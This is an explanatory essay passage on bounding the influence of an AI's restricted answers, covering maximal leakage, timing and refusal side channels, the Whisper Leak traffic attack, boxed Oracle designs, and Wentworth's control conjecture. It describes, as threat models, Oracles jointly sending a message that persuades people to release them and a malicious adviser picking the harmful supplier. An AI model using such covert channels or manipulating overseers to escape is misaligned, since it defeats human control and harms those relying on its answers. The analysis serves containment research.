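Maximal leakage averages over outputs, so a rare answer can leak much more, as with the machine's green warning light. Saeidian and colleagues prove that the probability of an output leaking more than L + log2(1/δ) bits is at most δ, even after later processing. For a yes-or-no answer, L is at most 1, so the probability of an answer leaking more than 11 bits is at most 1 in 1,024. This guarantee assumes that the observer has the right probabilities, and it fails if the AI gives the revealing answer more often than the observer expects.

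Calculating maximal leakage also requires knowing how the AI responds to every possible input. Issa and colleagues show that the number of samples needed to estimate it grows at least in proportion to 1/θ, where θ is a lower limit on the probability of the rarest input. If an AI behaves differently for one patient in a million, the estimate could require data from millions of patients. An operator without such data can still use the ceiling of log2(N), which holds however the AI behaves.

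### Silence, length and timing

Ordinary software can restrict a language model's answers to a list. Red Hat (2025) gives an example for vLLM, a program that runs language models. Without restrictions, a model asked for a colour might reply that it doesn't see colour but thinks green is a lovely option. With an explicit list, vLLM guarantees that the answer is "red", "blue" or "green", a limit of 1.58 bits.

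The software's list of allowed answers may still omit some possible outcomes. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs*, a feature that makes a model follow a given format, can restrict a value to a fixed set, but the model can still refuse for safety reasons, and a program can detect the refusal. If a doctor can see a refusal, four treatments become five outcomes and the limit rises from 2 bits to about 2.32. If the format includes a free-text field for explaining the answer, the limit is again hundreds or thousands of bits.

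A count of the possible answers must include every difference the reader can notice. For example, an AI that may answer only "yes" or "no" might still control when the answer arrives and how many spaces follow it.

| What the reader can notice | Possible outcomes | Limit (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| The word | 2 | 1 |
| The word, or no answer | 3 | 1.58 |
| Also the second within a minute at which the answer arrives | 121 | 6.9 |
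| Also whether 0 to 99 spaces follow the word | 12,001 | 13.6 |

Most readers would never time the answer or count its spaces, but a program that receives it might record both. A trusted program could restore the limit of 1 bit by retyping the word and releasing it at a fixed time, with a default answer if the AI gives none.

Programmers have previously underestimated how much a program's silence can reveal. In *Termination-Insensitive Noninterference Leaks More Than Just a Bit*, Askarov, Hunt and colleagues examine security tools that ignore termination. The usual justification was that whether a program finishes reveals at most one bit. Their counterexample is a program that prints 0, 1, 2 and so on, then enters an endless loop after printing a secret number. The secret affects only where the printing stops, so the last number printed reveals it. Existing tools accepted such programs as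 secure.

Counting gives the right limit here if it includes every place where the program can stop. After a million possible outputs, there are about a million possible stopping points, or about 20 bits. This can reveal all of a 20-digit binary secret, but it raises the chance of guessing a random 128-digit binary secret to only about 3 in 10^33. Askarov and colleagues prove more generally that programs accepted by these tools can't reliably leak a secret much faster than this one does.

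The number of outcomes also depends on who is watching. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) studied an eavesdropper who can see a chatbot's encrypted traffic. Encryption hides the words but preserves the size of each piece of data, apart from a small constant. Chatbots usually send an answer in pieces as they write it, so the eavesdropper sees a sequence of sizes and delays.

McDonald and Bar Or trained classifiers to recognise questions about whether money laundering is legal, using 100 wordings of the question and 11,716 unrelated questions. For 17 of the 28 models they tested, they estimated that an eavesdropper could pick out 5% to 20% of the target conversations without false alarms, even if only one conversation in 10,000 was about the topic. Adding random padding, sending tokens in groups and inserting dummy data each made the attack less effective, but none stopped it. An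 operator who counts only the words an AI may write would miss this leak.

### An Oracle with a list of safe answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke's design for a confined question-answering AI, or Oracle, applies the counting idea directly. The operator writes a list of answers that are all safe to read, and the Oracle can only choose from that list. The list has to be short enough that it can't contain a message that would manipulate people into releasing the Oracle. The Oracle's reward depends on how useful its choice turns out to be.

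In one of their examples, someone wants to know which of several research projects is most likely to succeed. That person funds the Oracle's choice and another project picked at random from the list, then rewards the Oracle according to how much better its choice did. The random project is the baseline, much as the blind pick is in the counting limit.

Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that lists of safe answers may not be safe in combination. Suppose an operator is confident that any 5-bit message is safe, but has a question with 1,024 possible answers. The operator could ask one Oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. Each Oracle has only 32 possible messages, but together they can send any of 1,024, and the operator never checked those combinations. If the operator can't judge the first half until the second arrives, each Oracle might supply half of a message that persuades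 people to release both Oracles.

Their remedy is to check the first Oracle's answer, reward that Oracle and shut it down before starting the second. This works only if someone can verify the first half without the second, so the design suits questions that split into small parts people can check separately.

Combinations can be dangerous even without manipulation. Suppose a list has 32 drugs, each harmless alone, but five pairs are fatal when taken together. The counting limit for one answer is zero, because no single drug can kill. With two answers, 10 of the 1,024 ordered pairs are fatal, so the blind base rate is 10 in 1,024. Multiplying that by the 1,024 possible pairs gives a limit of 10, which rules nothing out because a probability can't exceed 1. An AI that picks both drugs could choose a fatal pair for every patient.

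### Repeated questions

If each of k answers comes from a list of N, there are N^k possible series. Twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish 1,048,576 possibilities, so they could turn a harm with a blind probability of one in a million into a near certainty. Dwork and colleagues prove that the count is still the product of the list sizes when each question depends on the earlier answers, because those answers determine the next question. If the person also chooses questions using other information, the limit has to hold for each way of choosing them.

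Bounds on maximal leakage add over repeated outputs in the same way. *Generalization Error Bounds Via Rényi-, f-Divergences and Maximal Leakage* (2019) proves that if one output leaks at most k1 bits, and the next leaks at most k2 bits whatever the first was, the two together leak at most k1 + k2. Maximal leakage depends only on which hidden inputs are possible, so it doesn't matter that the first output changes their probabilities. The first output can also rule some inputs out, but that cannot increase the leakage of the second.

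The sum can be much too high when outputs repeat the same information. Suppose an AI reports whether a patient is ill and is wrong 10% of the time. One report leaks 0.85 bits, so the sum gives a limit of 1.70 bits for two. But if the errors are independent, two reports leak only 0.85 bits. When they agree, the best guess is the same as after one report, and when they disagree, they cancel out. Three reports leak 0.96 bits, and no number of reports can leak more than 1 bit about a patient who is either ill or healthy. Makur and Singh (2025), in *Bounds on Maximal Leakage over Bayesian Networks*, derive tighter limits for some systems in which outputs depend on one another, by subtracting a term for behaviour that does not depend on the input.

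Small differences can also accumulate over sessions. *Observer-Quotient Security* (2026) considers an observer trying to tell which of two hidden situations is real. If switching between the situations changes the probability of any set of observations by at most 0.1 percentage points per session, the change over 50 sessions is at most five points. Over 1,000 sessions, the limit reaches 100 points and guarantees nothing. The 0.1-point limit must also hold given everything the observer saw in earlier sessions, so measuring it in a fresh session isn't enough.

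The same applies to the base rate in the counting limit. If a person comes to rely on an AI, its hundredth answer may have effects that its first would not have had, so the operator needs a base rate for whole series of answers. In Oberman's model of an adviser that can build up a person's reliance, resetting the adviser's memory often enough removes its incentive to do so but doesn't recover the value the person has already lost.

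## When does a small number of bits mean a small influence?

The limits on outcomes from a trusted source and from counting are both multiplicative. An n-bit answer can make a harm at most 2^n times as likely as the base rate. But people who expect little from an answer because it has few bits often assume that each bit adds a small, fixed amount of control over events. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, turned that intuition into a mathematical conjecture, since shown to be false, that a system that observes n more bits about the world gains at most n more bits of control over it. The conjecture would have limited what anyone could do with a short answer, because an AI's answer is something its reader observes. The multiplicative limit still holds in the counterexample to the conjecture.

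### Control as a channel capacity

Wentworth's definition treats steering the world like sending a message. A controller receives a random goal G, observes some fact O about the world, and takes an action A. The action and the fact together produce an outcome Y. The amount of control is the mutual information I(G;Y), maximized over ways of choosing actions, which is how much an onlooker who sees only the outcome could learn about the goal. A controller that can bring about any of eight outcomes on request has 3 bits of control, and one whose outcomes don't depend on the goal has none.

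In Shannon's terms, the goal is the message, the outcome is the received signal, and O is noise that the sender can see and the receiver can't. The conjecture is then

control with O − control without O ≤ H(O).

A staircase lamp is an example in which observing one bit adds exactly one bit of control. The lamp has two switches and is on when they are in different positions, a rule that logicians call exclusive or (XOR). A coin toss sets the upstairs switch, and the controller sets the downstairs one. If the controller can't see the upstairs switch, the lamp is on half the time whatever the controller does, so the controller has no control over it. If the controller can see the upstairs switch, it can turn the lamp on or off at will, which is 1 bit of control.

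Some realistic channels behave the same way. In *On Error Exponents of Encoder-Assisted Communication Systems*, Merhav (2020) describes a result by Lapidoth and Marti about a helper who measures the noise on a line and gives the sender R bits about it per transmitted symbol. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the capacity rises by exactly R. When the signal and noise have equal power, the line carries 0.5 bits per symbol without help and 2.5 with two bits of help. The helper describes a tiny part of the noise very accurately and ignores the rest, and the sender cancels that part in advance. Merhav finds that this is essentially equivalent to adding a second, noiseless line with a capacity of R.

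### A password that guards a million bits

The counterexample is a channel that can carry a million bits but has a random 50-bit password. The controller enters a password guess and a million-bit message. If the guess is right, the channel outputs the message. Otherwise, it outputs zero.

A controller that doesn't know the password has a 1 in 2^50 chance of guessing it, so its control is about 1,000,000 / 2^50 bits, or roughly a billionth of a bit. A controller that knows the password has about a million bits of control. Under the conjecture, knowing the password could add at most 50 bits of control, but it actually adds nearly a million.

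Seeing a one-bit password can increase control by more than the additive limit allows. Suppose the password guards a 100-bit message, and a wrong guess produces a blank. A controller that has to guess gets half its messages through, which gives it 50 bits of control. A controller that sees the password has 100 bits of control, so one bit of information adds 50 bits of control.

| Case | Bits observed | Control without them (bits) | Control with them (bits) | Chance of the wanted outcome without them | Chance with them |
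|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staircase lamp | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| One-digit password | 1 | 50 | 100 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 50-digit password | 50 | about 10^−9 | about 1,000,000 | 1/2^50 | 1 |

The chance of the wanted outcome stays within the multiplicative limit in every row. It doubles with one observed bit and increases by a factor of exactly 2^50 with 50. It can't increase further, because 50 bits can lead to at most 2^50 different guesses.

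An additive rule does hold if "bits of control" measures how improbable success is, as in *Measuring Optimization Power*. That measure is log2(1/p), where p is roughly the chance that a random selection would produce an equally good outcome. Opening the channel then takes 50 bits, and the 50 observed bits account for all of them. Observing n bits can multiply an outcome's probability by at most 2^n, so it adds at most n to the base-2 logarithm of that probability. Capacity also counts how many different outcomes become available once the channel is open, and the length of the password doesn't limit that number.

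In the discussion of the counterexample, some people guessed that one observed bit could do little more than double the capacity, while others saw no reason for any cap. For a bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, a short argument gives a cap. A controller that can't see the bit can assume whichever value would give it more control, and act accordingly. The assumption is right half the time. An onlooker who later learned the bit would therefore get at least half as much information about the goal as a fully informed controller could convey. Learning the bit is worth at most 1 bit to the onlooker, so

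control without the bit ≥ ½ × control with the bit − 1.

One observed bit can thus at most double the control and then add two bits to it. For n observed bits, the same argument gives a limit of 2^n × (control without them + n).

### Are locks typical of the world?

One objection to the counterexample is that it seems contrived. People design locks so that a small secret has a large effect, but most of the world doesn't work that way. If it did, short formulas would produce enormous results, as in magic.

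One objection is that some knowledge takes few bits to state but seems to have a large influence. Naming the catalyst that helps turn nitrogen and hydrogen into ammonia takes very few bits, and chemists who know it can make huge quantities of fertiliser and explosives. One response is that this is knowledge about the laws of nature, not about the current state of the world. Someone running an ammonia plant must also know that each tank holds the right gas at the right purity, and they need more of this knowledge as they produce more. Discovering the laws also took many observations.

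*One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization*, a follow-up on the forum LessWrong by the user dr s (2023), worked out some of what this requires in a toy world. The world is a string of N bits that changes by fixed rules, which are reversible like the laws of physics at the smallest scale. One region holds the controller's action, another what it observes, and a third is the target. A simple lock compares two bits and, if they match, swaps two others. It has to swap them because copying would erase whatever was in the target.

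This lock moves one bit into the target using three instructions, each naming the positions of three bits. In a world of a billion bits, a position takes 30 bits to write down, so describing the lock takes 270 bits. The lock also uses up two "fuel" bits, which start with known values and end up unpredictable. With a more powerful basic instruction, the lock needs only one instruction and no fuel, but naming its four positions still takes 120 bits.

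A lock that moves a million bits would need a million such instructions, which take 120 million bits to write out in full. But if the positions follow a regular pattern, a loop can describe them all in about 140 bits. So the rules take up more bits than the controller gains if they are written out in full, but can take up far fewer if they are compressed. The post concludes that a single bit can unlock any amount of control, even in a reversible world, if the world is already set up for it.

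A controller that doesn't know all the rules gradually loses this leverage. In a world of N bits where a fraction u of the instructions is unknown, those instructions scramble the bits that the controller relies on, and the number still intact after t steps is proportional to e^(−ut/N). With a million bits and a tenth of the instructions unknown, half of the bits it relies on would be scrambled after about 7 million steps.

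Whether locks are rare in nature matters less for AI answers, because people read these answers in places full of locks. A hospital has doctors, pharmacies and supplies ready to turn the single letter "C" into a course of treatment. Other people provided all of that before the AI answered, and none of it counts towards the answer's bits. Similarly, someone had already built the million-bit channel before the controller learned the password. Even a perfectly informed controller can't have more control than the logarithm of the number of actions open to it, so learning the password only lets it use capacity that was already there. Judging the possible effect of a short answer therefore requires looking at what its reader is able to do.

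### Measured information and entropy

There is a proved limit that looks very much like Wentworth's conjecture. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, studied how far a controller can reduce the entropy of a system's state. They compare open-loop control, which acts without looking, with closed-loop control, which measures the system first. Their theorem is

ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C),

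where ΔH is the reduction in entropy, X is the system's initial state and C is the state of the controller after it has measured the system. Each bit of measured information can remove at most one bit of entropy beyond what open-loop control could achieve. Touchette and Lloyd call feedback control "essentially a zero sum game" and compare the controller to Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that sorts gas molecules by watching them.

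Their main example has the same structure as the staircase lamp. A system is in state 0 or 1, and the controller can either leave it alone or flip it. Flipping a random bit without looking leaves it just as random. A controller that sees the state can flip every 1 and leave every 0, so the system always ends in state 0 and its entropy falls by 1 bit. If the sensor is wrong 10% of the time, it supplies 0.53 bits of information and the entropy falls by the same amount.

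Locks don't violate this theorem, because of how it defines ΔH_open. As Touchette and Lloyd's fuller paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, makes explicit, this term is the best open-loop result from any starting distribution, not just the actual one. Suppose a random 50-bit password protects a store of a million random bits, and entering the password resets the whole store to zeros. A controller that has seen the password removes a million bits of entropy after observing only 50. But in one possible starting distribution, the password is always the same. A controller that always enters that password removes a million bits without observing anything, so ΔH_open is a million bits and the limit is 1,000,050 bits. That limit is too high to restrict what someone can do with the password.

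It also limits only the total reduction, not what each further bit adds. Suppose a computer picks a random string of five binary digits, and a player who has seen some of them guesses the whole string. If the guess is right, the computer resets the string to 00000. Otherwise the string stays as it was. A player who fills in the unseen digits with 1s gets these results:

| Digits seen | Chance of a right guess | Entropy afterwards (bits) | Reduction (bits) | Limit from the theorem (bits) |
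|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/32 | 4.94 | 0.06 | 1 |
| 1 | 1/16 | 4.85 | 0.15 | 2 |
| 2 | 1/8 | 4.64 | 0.36 | 3 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 4.11 | 0.89 | 4 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 2.83 | 2.17 | 5 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 6 |

Each digit is one bit of information, but the first removes less than a tenth of a bit of entropy and the last removes 2.83 bits. An AI that reveals one digit of a password therefore affects someone who knows none of the other digits very differently from someone who knows all of them. The chance of a right guess doubles in both cases, but for the second person it rises from one half to one.

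Entropy is also a poor measure of harm. The entropy of whether a bridge survives is zero if the bridge is certain to stand, and also zero if it is certain to collapse. Someone who learns how to destroy the bridge can therefore reduce that entropy as much as someone who learns how to save it.

### Two acceptable suppliers

One bit can be enough to cause near-certain harm, even without a lock. Suppose a factory needs a safety valve and has two approved suppliers, North and South. One supplier's valves fail 96% of the time, and the other's fail 2% of the time. The buyer has no idea which is which and asks an AI that may answer only "North" or "South".

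If the buyer tossed a coin, the valve would fail 49% of the time. The AI's answer is at most one bit, so by the counting limit it can at most double that rate, to 98%. An AI that knows which supplier is bad and always names it raises the rate to 96%. The limit is correct and almost exact, but it hardly protects the buyer.

Checking the answer doesn't help either. Both names are on the approved list, so an inspector who reads "North" sees nothing wrong. A list of safe-to-read answers, as in Armstrong and O'Rourke's design, would also include both. The danger comes from which name goes with which state of the world, and the inspector knows no more about that than the buyer does.

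The same single bit would be harmless if failures were rare. If the bad supplier's valves failed once in 1,000 and the good supplier's once in 100,000, choosing by coin toss would lead to a failure about once in 2,000 purchases. The AI could raise that rate to at most about 1 in 1,000. In general, a harm with base rate r stays unlikely under n bits of influence only if n is well below log2(1/r). That threshold is about 11 bits for the rare failures and 1.03 bits for the common ones, so even one bit is close to the threshold when failures are common.

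The factor of two also applies only to a comparison with a coin toss. Suppose a buyer who checks references picks the good supplier nine times in ten, so the valve fails 11.4% of the time. If this buyer stops checking and follows the malicious AI, the failure rate rises to 96%, more than eight times as high. The count still gives one bit, but under this buyer's own choices the bad supplier's name has a probability of 0.1 and a surprisal of 3.3 bits, so the failure rate could rise by up to a factor of ten.

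### One answer with many readers

The number of bits in an answer doesn't depend on how many people read it. If each failed valve costs £10,000, the malicious answer adds £4,700 to a buyer's expected loss compared with a coin toss, because it raises the chance of failure by 47 percentage points.

| Buyers who follow the answer | Bits in the answer | Added expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | £4,700 |
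| 1,000 | 1 | £4.7 million |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | £4.7 billion |

Each buyer's chance of failure still less than doubles, so the influence bound holds for each buyer. But the bound limits a probability, and the expected loss across a million buyers is a million times the expected loss for one.

A shared answer also leads everyone to make the same mistake. If ten buyers each toss a coin to choose between two suppliers, the probability that all ten choose the bad one is 1 in 1,024, but if they all follow the same malicious answer, it is 1. One bit appears to have raised the probability by a factor of 1,024, which should take ten bits.

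The two situations differ in more than the content of the answer. The right base rate for a shared answer comes from one coin toss that all ten buyers follow, which leads all ten to choose the bad supplier half the time. The malicious AI doubles that probability, as the limit allows. The rest of the increase, from 1 in 1,024 to 1 in 2, comes from the buyers' decision to follow a common source, and it would occur even if that source had no information about the suppliers.

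This effect is far larger with a million buyers. If they choose separately and their valves fail independently, about 490,000 valves fail, and the chance of more than 900,000 failures is below 1 in 2^500,000. If they all follow one coin toss, that chance is about one half. An operator who calculates the base rate from people acting separately could therefore conclude that a mass failure is impossible, even though a single uninformed answer that everyone follows would cause one half the time.

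This can happen even when each reader gets a separate answer. Buyers who ask a deterministic model the same question all get the same reply, and different models can give the same answer too, as with the metaphors comparing time to a river. If several models recommended the same bad supplier, buyers who thought they were getting independent advice would fail together.

A small number of bits does limit how well an adviser can tailor its answer to each reader. Suppose North is the bad supplier for 60% of the million buyers and South is for the rest, because each supplier ships from different factories in different regions. The most harmful single answer is "North", which leads to failures for 58.4% of buyers. An adviser that could send each buyer a separate one-bit answer, up to a million bits in all, could raise that to 96%.
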